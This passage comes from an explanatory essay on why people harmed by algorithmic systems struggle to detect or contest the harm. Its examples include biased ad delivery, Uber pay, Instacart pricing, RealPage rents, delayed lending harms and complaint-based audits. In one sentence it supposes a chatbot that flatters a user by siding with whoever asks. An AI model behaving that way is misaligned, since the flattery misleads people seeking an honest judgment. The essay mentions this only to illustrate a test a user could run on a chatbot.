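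The same difficulty arises when a human makes the final decision. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that give an expert, such as a doctor, a set of likely answers. The system can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone. The paper's method finds settings that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses. A patient with a wrong diagnosis cannot tell whether the doctor would have got it right without the system, and the doctor may not know either.

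### How many people a better system can harm

Even with data on everyone, the employment service cannot count the people its system harmed, let alone identify them. Suppose 60% of jobseekers have a job after six months when the system chooses their course, compared with 55% when caseworkers did. The system could have helped a few people and harmed nobody, or helped many and harmed almost as many. The table shows three populations that would produce identical figures.

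| Jobseekers who would have a job | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| Only with the system | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Only with a caseworker | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| *Total with the system* | *60%* | *60%* | *60%* |
| *Total with caseworkers* | *55%* | *55%* | *55%* |

The people harmed are those who would have a job only with a caseworker. They all belong to the 55% who would have a job with caseworkers, so they cannot exceed 55%. They also all belong to the 40% who have no job with the system, so they cannot exceed 40%, which is the tighter limit. At the other end, the share helped must exceed the share harmed by exactly 5 points, and it can do so with nobody harmed. The general rule is:

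max(0, old rate − new rate) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(old rate, 1 − new rate)

The lower limit is above zero only if the system does worse on average. If the figure were 50% instead of 60%, at least 5% of jobseekers must have lost out.

The supervisor is among the 40% without a job, but she learns nothing from these figures about whether the system harmed her. It may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed 40% of jobseekers, which would mean everyone without a job, including her.

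A larger sample or a randomised trial would not help, because even the best possible trial would only confirm the 60% and the 55%. Kallus proves that data can determine the exact share of people harmed only in unusual cases, such as when everything known about a person makes the result under one of the options certain. The rule gives a range of 0 to 20% for both medical treatments, though one harms nobody and the other harms 10% of patients. Doctors could tell the treatments apart by examining how patients died, since an allergic reaction leaves evidence, but a job that the supervisor never got leaves none.

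Kallus shows how to narrow the range by using what is known about people beforehand. The method calculates limits for each kind of person and then averages them. This could narrow the range if, for example, half the jobseekers are under 45, half are older, and the system suits the two groups very differently.

| Group | Job with the system | Job with a caseworker | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
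| Under 45 | 90% | 50% | 0 to 10% |
| 45 and over | 30% | 60% | 30 to 60% |
| Everyone | 60% | 55% | 15 to 35% |

The service now knows that its better system keeps at least 15% of jobseekers out of a job they would otherwise have had. If the supervisor is 50, 70% of her group have no job with the system, and between 30% and 60% of the whole group have none because of it. The chance that the system harmed her, given that she has no job, is therefore between 43% and 86%. That might be enough to justify a complaint, but only the service can do the calculation.

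The service could use the system for younger jobseekers and caseworkers for older ones, which would raise the overall rate to 75%. Up to 20% of jobseekers could still miss out on a job they would have found with the other option. Kallus shows that it is always possible for the best policy of this kind to harm nobody, and nearly always possible for it to harm some people.

Kallus reanalysed a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from public and private providers. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months, so a policymaker might reasonably have made the change, especially if it saved money. The averages alone left open the possibility that this harmed nobody. When Kallus took account of what the researchers had recorded about each person before the experiment, the lower limit on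 the share harmed rose above zero and stayed there after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have lost out. The range narrowed only somewhat because these personal details were not very informative.

Kallus acknowledges that nobody can identify these people for certain, and suggests looking first at the groups that did worse on average. The method also relies on the outcome the service measures. If the service counts any job as a success, the method will not count someone as harmed when the system steered them from a permanent post into a week of temporary work.

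### Job advertisements that people never see

Advertising platforms make very many decisions of this kind. An employer that buys an advertisement on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform decides who within that audience sees it, partly by predicting who will respond. The prediction is a proxy for who would benefit from the advertisement. If women have rarely clicked on advertisements for mechanics, the platform will show new ones mostly to men, including some with no interest in the job, and pass over women who would have applied.

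Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying Facebook advertisements with identical instructions about whom to reach. Advertisements for jobs in the timber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. They also ran advertisements with images so transparent that people saw a blank space but software could still read them. Delivery was still skewed, so the platform's automated analysis of the images must have contributed to the effect, along with any influence from users' reactions.

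Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether differences in people's qualifications could explain the skew. They advertised pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but different workforces, such as driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a more male audience than the Instacart one. LinkedIn did not, which suggests that a platform can avoid this kind of skew.

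Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran similar tests using real vacancies in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, while women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

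Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025, the Institute found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the petitioners' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, describes the reasoning. The Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service covered by equal treatment law and accepted that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

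France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that Global Witness and two French organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Neither body can force Meta to change its algorithm.

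In the United States, another organisation, Real Women in Trucking (2022), filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleging systemic sex and age discrimination in job advertising on Facebook.

A woman who missed the mechanic's advertisement could not have brought the case with her own evidence. Suppose a million people use Facebook in a region, half of them women, and the employer's budget pays for 10,000 people to see the advertisement. If 91% of the viewers are men, 900 women see it. If men and women were equally likely to see it, about 5,000 women would, so the skew reduces the number by about 4,100. But 499,100 women did not see the advertisement, so the chance that any particular one of them would have seen it under equal delivery is less than 1 in 100.

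Telling her that an algorithm chooses her advertisements would not change this. Even Facebook could not say which women would have seen the job advertisement under a different delivery rule, because the audience would have varied each time with who was online and which other advertisers were bidding. The harm to women as a group is measurable, but there may be no specific set of victims to identify. She would also have to show that she would have noticed the advertisement, applied and got the job.

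The size of the harm also depends on the benchmark. If women are less interested in mechanics' jobs, an even split may not be the right comparison, and showing the advertisement to equal numbers of men and women might fill fewer vacancies. Global Witness's tests did not measure how many women would have applied, but they showed a large skew, which was enough under equal treatment law to require an explanation from Meta. MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged that data on sex can be part of the algorithm. Meta had also said that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex, but the skew in these tests arose after the advertiser had made its choices.

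### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, even when they know the work well and have a reason to pay attention. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed this with a randomised trial of software developers in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

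Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

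The developers could not check their impression because they did each task only once. Someone who fixes a bug in two hours with AI never finds out that it might have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Working with AI may also feel faster, since the developer types less and spends more time waiting and reviewing. The trial covered only 16 people on projects they knew very well, and METR warned against applying the slowdown to other developers. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because the developers' estimate differed from the measured result by nearly 40 percentage points.

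The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR began another round in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (margin: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (margin: 15% less to 9% more). METR regarded these figures as unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. If people held back the tasks where AI helps most, the true saving would be larger. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

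The same reluctance makes the comparison harder to run each year. A developer who always uses AI loses her sense of how long tasks used to take, and researchers find fewer people willing to work without it so they can measure the difference.

### An applicant who applied twice

One job applicant was able to see how a company would have treated her if she had been younger. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In March 2020, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth, and the company immediately rejected her. The next day, she sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sued the company in 2022.

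The Commission alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, excluding more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the allegation. The alleged rule was a simple instruction written by a person and did not involve machine learning.

Her two applications were far better evidence than one refusal. Suppose a sound process would reverse 5% of rejections on a second attempt, perhaps because another recruiter looks at the application. A process with an age rule would reverse nearly all of them for qualified people who claimed to be younger. The likelihood ratio is then about 20. The woman the bank refused would have needed about 470 decisions to reach the same ratio.

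Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who doesn't change the input cannot tell from an AI system's ordinary behaviour whether the system expects the same result for a person as it would if she belonged to another group. However much behaviour the observer records, it remains possible that there is no difference, so the record cannot prove unfairness of this kind. It also cannot show that the system is close to fair, because the range of possible differences is always as wide as the outcome scale itself. The iTutorGroup applicant went beyond observation by changing only her date of birth.

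### When people can test a system themselves

The test worked because the loss was the decision itself, which arrived within a day. She could change the one detail that mattered and apply again without the company linking the two applications. The software gave consistent answers, so a different result pointed to the changed birth date. She also already suspected that her age was the reason. An applicant with no suspicion would have to vary her name, address, school and employment gaps one at a time, and might miss a rule that combined two of them.

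Online quotes often meet these conditions. Someone shopping for car insurance can edit the postcode or occupation on a form and see the price change. Similarly, a woman who has quarrelled with her flatmate could describe the quarrel to a chatbot as herself and then, in a new conversation, as the flatmate. If the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, she has found that it was flattering her. But she still would not know whether she would have apologised if she had never asked it.

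Many other systems do not allow a second attempt. A bank checks an applicant's identity and credit file, and giving it false information may be a crime. The health software in Obermeyer's study took its data from insurance records, so patients had nothing to fill in. A woman could open another Facebook account as a man, but the new account would have no history. Even on the same account, the advertisements would change from day to day, so she would need many accounts to detect a pattern. Global Witness avoided this problem by acting as the advertiser, which let it see the make-up of the whole audience.

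Repetition can sometimes replace a perfect second attempt. A developer could copy METR's method by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown, the number of tasks she would need in each condition is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / (ln 1.19)² ≈ 187

The 0.6 is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time, roughly the spread that METR's margin of error implies. At two hours a task, 374 tasks would take her about 19 working weeks, and the tools would probably change in that time. The supervisor cannot use this method because she will lose her warehouse job and choose a course only once.

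Even a successful test shows only that a detail affected the decision, not whether it should have. The birth date exposed a fault because the law already says that age should not decide who gets the job. If the roofer's bank had an online loan calculator, she could enter the same yearly income in equal monthly amounts and see the refusal change to an offer. That would prove that uneven income counts against her, but not that the bank is wrong to predict first-year payments.

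## Losses too small or too late to be noticed

The roofer lost enough credit to buy a van and learned of it within days. Other losses are too small to be worth a complaint, or occur long after the decision that caused them. A person may then do nothing, even if she knows about the decision, dislikes the result and could find out how the system should have treated her.

### The cost of complaining about $2

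Suppose a phone company's billing model overcharges 10 million customers by $2 each, for a total of $20 million. A customer who notices the charge needs about an hour to find the right form, wait on hold and make her case. If she values her time at $15 an hour and is certain to win, complaining leaves her $13 worse off. If she has only a 50% chance of winning, the overcharge would have to exceed $30 for a complaint to be worth her time.

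Some people complain anyway, out of principle or annoyance. If one customer in 100,000 does, the company receives 100 complaints and can refund them all for a total of $200. Finding out why the model added the charge would cost far more, so the company's cheapest response is to give the refunds and leave the model unchanged.

If a complaint led the company to repair the model, the repair would be worth $20 million to the customers as a group, but almost all of that would go to people other than the complainant. Each customer therefore does best if someone else complains. Class actions, in which one case covers everybody with the same claim, are partly a response to this problem. A law firm could spend $5 million on the case and still leave customers with $15 million, but it would first have to learn about the charge.

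A phone bill at least lists the charge. Small losses are harder to see in amounts that vary anyway. Suppose a household's weekly grocery bill has a standard deviation of $20, and a pricing algorithm adds $2 to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the household would need this many weeks of bills from before the change, and as many again from after it:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 2)² ≈ 1,570

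That is 30 years on each side.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) describes three reasons why people fail to challenge harmful uses of AI, which it calls the knowledge gap, threshold and egocentrism problems. A person has a knowledge gap if she doesn't know about the harm or cannot prove that the system caused it. She faces the threshold problem if she knows about the harm but thinks it is insignificant or too small to be worth challenging. The egocentrism problem arises when she accepts a practice in return for some personal gain, which can also undermine anyone who tries to object on her behalf. The $2 charge is an example of the threshold problem, and the Swedish parents had a knowledge gap.

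Smuha also separates harms by whose interests they damage. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to stop an innocent Black man, he suffers an individual harm. The sum of such harms to everyone the system misidentifies because of their skin colour is a collective harm. Smuha argues that the system also causes a societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

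On this account the phone company's customers suffer a collective harm, and a lawyer can add up their losses and recover them. This doesn't work for a societal harm, such as judges coming to rely on a risk score they cannot assess. A resident who never goes to court still has an interest in judges who understand their own decisions, but she has no loss of her own to claim for, and EU law usually expects claimants to show one. Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which gives members of the public rights to information and to challenge some official decisions without showing personal harm.

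A critic could object that almost anything might count as an interest of society, so the category gives a regulator little guidance. Smuha accepts that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that existing indexes divide the rule of law into parts that researchers can assess.

Adding up small harms one by one may also understate the total. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, gives the example of data collection, where one item may reveal little about someone's life but a hundred may reveal a lot. No single event is then worth a complaint, so the person would have to object to the whole series.

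### Uber drivers' pay

Uber drivers in the UK lost money in amounts that were hard to see on any one trip. Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, according to location, time and other factors, some of which Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

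Some drivers suspected that Uber was taking more. One reported earning £32 for a trip that the passenger had paid £64 for. Another said that when he challenged Uber about the difference, it replied that he had seen the price up front and accepted it.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested this suspicion using records obtained through drivers' right under data protection law to a copy of their own data. The researchers' partner Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests such data for gig workers, supplied the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files without trip ID numbers, so the researchers matched fares to payments by their times.

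| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour a driver spends on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Hourly pay, including waiting time (114 drivers) | £18.52 | £17.07 |

The last row covers the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Of these, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

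Uber's claim that its share has stayed stable is consistent with the first row. Its average share per trip can stay the same while its income rises, because it takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £40. Under the old rule, Uber kept 25% of each fare, or £12.50 in total. If it now keeps 15% of the cheap fare and 35% of the expensive one, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £1.50 + £14 = £15.50. Since December 2024 Uber has shown drivers a weekly average share, which would not reveal this pattern.

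A driver would have struggled to detect the average fall of £1.45 an hour from his own earnings. If his hourly pay varied from week to week with a standard deviation of £3, he would have needed about 67 weeks of earnings from before the change and another 67 from after it, by the formula used for the grocery bill. But over a year of 40-hour weeks with six weeks off, the loss comes to almost £2,700, which he might well have fought over if he had lost it all at once.

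Dynamic pricing also made drivers' experience less useful as a benchmark. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay the next year. Trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 worse than guessing the average would have. Trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well again, so drivers may be able to relearn the patterns. But they would then be learning what Uber pays now, and could easily take it for the normal rate.

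The drivers in the study volunteered, perhaps because they already had grievances, so they may not represent the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. Binns and colleagues also say that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers changed too. The changes in Uber's share of the fare are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the old share was fixed.

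In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam. It covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*. One of them, Kola Oba, said he compared offers with a colleague for the same trip and found that the colleague was offered £27 and he was offered £23. He thought this was because he had often accepted cheap trips before. Uber attributed such gaps to GPS data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing, and denied that they reflected a driver's past behaviour. The drivers could not tell from the two offers which explanation was right.

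The claimants' economists estimate that 48% of Dutch drivers have lost an average of €7,508 a year, as Diario Libre's *Los conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema* (2026) reports. Uber "categorically" rejects the accusations and says that drivers are free to refuse any trip. The court has not ruled yet.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, bought Eversight in 2022 for its AI pricing software. The software shows different shoppers different prices for the same item and measures how much they buy. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment, and that each one would see only a few small changes, which it called "negligible". It also said the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%.

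Three American organisations tested this in September 2025, and Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports the results. They asked volunteers to fill an Instacart basket with the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop at the same time, and to send in screenshots of the prices. Across five tests in four cities, 437 people took part and 193 submitted complete and correct records.

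About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. The gap between baskets averaged about 7%, which the researchers estimated would amount to $1,200 a year for a household of four.

The $1,200 is probably too high for most households, because it compares paying the high price all year with paying the low one. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random, by product category and location, and the researchers found no meaningful link between a shopper's prices and their age, race, sex or income. If Instacart reassigned shoppers from one test to the next, a household would sometimes have paid more and sometimes less. The volunteers were also not a representative sample, but two reliable screenshots of one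 item are enough to show that prices differed.

Instacart ended its tests of how much shoppers would pay on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). New York's attorney general noted in *Attorney General James Demands Answers from Instacart about Algorithmic Pricing* that shops and brands could apparently go on testing promotions and discounts. She also warned Instacart that it might be breaking a New York law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices.

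In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Uber, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. The inquiry is a market study, not a finding that any of them broke the law (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

### A loss that everyone shares

The Instacart volunteers found the differences by comparing prices. If Instacart had raised the price of eggs by 5% for everyone, all 193 screenshots would have matched.

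Software from the Texas company RealPage, which gave landlords daily recommendations on what to charge, may have had this kind of effect on American rents. Prosecutors said that it used confidential data that competing landlords had shared. Suppose such software raises every rent in a district by 5%, so that a flat worth $1,500 a month costs $1,575. A tenant who suspects that she is overpaying will check similar flats and find that they cost $1,575 too, so the comparison will not reveal the increase. Comparing groups would not reveal it either, because men and women, or Black and White tenants, would all pay the same 5% extra.

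Finding the overcharge requires an estimate of what rents would have been without the software, perhaps based on districts where few landlords used it or on the years before landlords adopted it. Such estimates are open to dispute, because rents also rise with wages, interest rates and a shortage of flats. RealPage maintains that its use of the data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (The MortgagePoint, *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm*, 2025).

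The US Justice Department settled its case against RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, but any confidential data it uses to train its software must now be at least a year old.

Renters sued separately, and on 15 October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who also deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. This is a substantial sum for most tenants, but they could easily miss it because every flat they could compare with theirs might have carried the same overcharge. About $222 million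 remains for renters after legal fees and expenses, but before the cost of contacting them. The plan guarantees approved claimants a first payment of at least $10.

If RealPage's software raised rents, it was working as its customers wished. Uber's pay algorithm may also have been working as Uber wished if it increased the company's income. These objectives are wrong from the point of view of tenants and drivers, but a company that received a well-founded complaint would have little reason of its own to change them.

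### 18 months before the first complaint

Now suppose the roofer's bank starts to offer loans with low payments for the first 18 months and much higher ones afterwards. Its model approves 10,000 of these loans a month. Some borrowers can afford the early payments but not the later ones. They are glad to have the loan and have nothing to complain about until month 19.

By then the bank has approved 180,000 loans. If 4% of the borrowers cannot manage the higher payments, 7,200 people already have a loan that will harm them. The bank has also gone 18 months without a complaint of this kind, which it could reasonably have taken as a sign that the model was working.

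If the bank retrains the model every quarter, it will be using the seventh version by the time the first complaint about the original arrives. A manager can truthfully reply that the bank no longer uses that model. But retraining would not have removed the fault, because the developers still train each version to predict missed payments in the first twelve months. All these loans look sound over that period, so new data would make the model more confident about them.

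The delay does more harm when lending is growing. If the number of loans rises by 5% a month, the bank approves about 2.4 times as many in month 19 as in month 1 (1.05¹⁸), but complaints in month 19 reflect the smaller number approved in month 1. Even if the bank corrects the model as soon as those complaints arrive, borrowers it has already approved will keep running into trouble for another 18 months.

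Smuha expects that societal harm will typically appear over the longer term, and only after many organisations have used a practice repeatedly. This delay makes the harm harder to identify and trace to a system, particularly where outsiders cannot see how the system works or who uses it.

### Lending rules that lower a group's credit scores

A rule designed to help a disadvantaged group can also do harm that appears only later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows this by modelling how borrowers' credit scores change after a bank's lending decisions. In its simulation with real credit score data, borrowers gained 75 points if they repaid and lost 150 if they defaulted. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds, the point at which the expected gain (75 × 2/3) equals the expected loss (150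 × 1/3).

Suppose a group of 1,000 loan applicants has a low average credit score. Repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. A bank that cares only about profit approves the 200 safest applicants, who have a 90% chance of repaying. Their scores rise by an average of 52.5 points, which raises the whole group's average by 10.5 points. A regulator then requires the bank to approve the same share of every group, so the bank approves another 300 people, who have a 50% chance of repaying. They lose an average of 37.5 points each. The combined effect of all 500 loans is to lower the group's average score by about 0.8 points.

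The rule looks like a success on the day of the decisions, because the approval rate has risen from 20% to 50% and 300 more people have the loans they asked for. About 150 of them will default. They will notice the default, but are likely to blame a lost job or their own mistakes rather than the rule.

Liu and colleagues found that equal approval rates across groups could raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed. The same was true of a rule that equalises approval rates among people who would repay. Liu and colleagues looked only one step ahead, but D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, simulated many rounds of lending. Compared with lending purely for profit, equalising approval among people who would repay widened the gap in scores between two groups, but it also gave the lower-scoring group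 many more loans.

These papers rely on simulations, so they show that delayed harm is possible but not how common it is. A bank could find out by following real borrowers for several years, but it would have to plan the study before it heard any complaints.

### Doctors who lose skill

AI can also cause delayed harm by changing the people who use it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied how well doctors perform without the tool after they have become used to it.

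Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

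The doctors would have had no easy way to notice the decline. The average doctor performed about 34 examinations without AI in the later period and found adenomas in about 8 patients, compared with the 10 expected at the earlier rate. A difference of two patients in three months could easily arise by chance.

Patients were even less able to notice, since someone whose doctor misses an adenoma is told that her result is normal. If she develops cancer, it may take years to appear. If she then asked whether AI played a part, her records would correctly show that the doctor had not used it in her examination.

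The evidence that AI caused the fall is suggestive but not strong. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so other changes could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that tired doctors may miss more. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the rate before its introduction. Doctors may have done worse even with help because they had lost skill, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain the rate equally well. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades.

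### Deadlines for appeals

Most rights to challenge a decision expire. People enrolled in the private Medicare plans described earlier have 65 days to appeal against a denial. An American worker who suspects discrimination normally has 180 days to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law. Deadlines are needed because memories fade and an organisation cannot keep every past decision open. But they often run from the date of the decision, so if a harm takes 18 months to appear, the right to challenge the decision can already have expired.

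Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre factory in Alabama, learned only near the end of her career that the company had long paid her less than men in the same job. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that she should have complained within 180 days of each decision about her pay. Congress changed the law two years later, so that every pay cheque affected by a discriminatory decision starts a new period for complaining.

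The same approach would work for drivers or tenants, who lose a little with each payment, but it would not help someone affected by a single decision, such as a borrower whose loan became unaffordable after 18 months.

A deadline can reduce what people recover even when their case succeeds, as it did in the renters' settlement. Private claimants under federal antitrust law have four years to sue. The settlement covers rent paid from 18 October 2018, exactly four years before renters filed the first of these lawsuits. Tenants whose landlords used the software before that date will receive nothing for the earlier months.

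Another solution is to start the time limit for claims when the person discovers the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, gives people three years to claim from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The directive applies to products sold from December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient harmed by a defective diagnostic tool might use it, but a borrower with an unaffordable loan could not.

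A longer deadline is also of limited use if the evidence is gone. Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that deletes the logs after six months could still reconsider a loan it approved a year earlier, but might no longer be able to tell which version of the model approved it, or why.

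## What complaint records reveal and what they miss

A bank can reject a complaint for arriving too late and still keep a record of it. Many such records together may reveal a fault that no single complaint could. The woman the bank refused could not show from her own results that the lending model was biased, but complaints from hundreds of refused applicants might.

Suppose again that the faulty model refuses 30% of women and 25% of men. Equal numbers of women and men apply, and refused women and men are equally likely to report it to a public database. Women will send 30 of every 55 reports, or 54.5%, although they make up 50% of applicants. After about 720 reports, the likelihood ratio in favour of a fault would typically reach 20. The people reporting don't need to know any refusal rates, as long as whoever runs the database knows that half the applicants are women.

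This works only if women and men are equally willing to report. If refused men were 1.2 times as likely to report as refused women, both sexes would send the same number of reports (25 × 1.2 = 30), and the records would show no sign of the fault. If the model were sound but refused women were 1.2 times as likely to report as refused men, women would again send 54.5% of the reports, making the model look faulty.

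### A database of reports about one system

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to draw conclusions from such reports despite this problem. It has four steps:

1. An administrator, such as a regulator or a charity, opens a database for reports about one system. Each report records some facts about the person, such as sex, age and race.
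2. The administrator finds out what share of all the people subject to the system belongs to each group. For a lending model, this means everyone who applied, including those the bank approved.
3. As reports arrive, the administrator compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the population.
4. The administrator raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population. β is a threshold that the administrator chooses.

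For example, if women over 60 make up 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, the administrator looks for evidence that they send more than 15% of the reports.

Groups can overlap, and they need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest that a database about a medicine could group patients by the batch they received, which might expose a manufacturing fault. The roofer's bank could group applicants by whether their income is seasonal. Suppose 2% of applicants have seasonal incomes, and the model refuses 90% of them and 25% of everyone else. If all refused applicants are equally likely to report, seasonal workers will send about 7% of the reports, more than three times their share of applicants. The bank could then see that the roofer's refusal was part of a pattern. But the reporting form would have to ask about seasonal income, so its designer would already have to suspect that seasonal income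 mattered.

### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

A group can be over-represented in complaint records because the system harms its members more often or because they report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, the rate at which people report divided by the rate at which they are harmed. This ratio differs slightly from the reporting rate defined earlier because it also counts reports from people the system did not harm.

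Let h be the average rate of harm in the population, and h_G the rate in group G. The average person then reports at a rate of ρ × h, and the average member of the group at a rate of ρ_G × h_G. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of the reports divided by its share of the population equals its rate of reporting divided by the average rate. Therefore:

over-representation = (ρ_G / ρ) × (h_G / h)

The last term is the relative risk, which is how many times more often the group suffers harm than the average. Suppose the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average. Dividing by b gives:

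relative risk ≥ β / b

In Dai and colleagues' example, the group reports harm at 1.75 times the population's rate (β), and readier reporting can account for a factor of at most 1.25 (b). The relative risk is therefore at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than the average. Suppose a system affects 100,000 people, 10,000 of them in the group, and the database receives 1,000 reports, 175 of them from the group. Group members then report at a rate of 1.75% and the population at 1%.

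The administrator cannot determine b from the reports and has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence. If group members report 1.75 times as readily as the average person, they may suffer no more harm than anyone else.

With stronger assumptions, the administrator can also estimate how common harm is within the group. Suppose a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.5. If unharmed members report at the average rate for the whole population and harmed members report at twice that rate, the system must have harmed half of the group. If harmed members instead report at six times the average rate, the same over-representation means the system has harmed only 10% of the group ((1.5 − 1) / (6 − 1)).

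### Checking after every report

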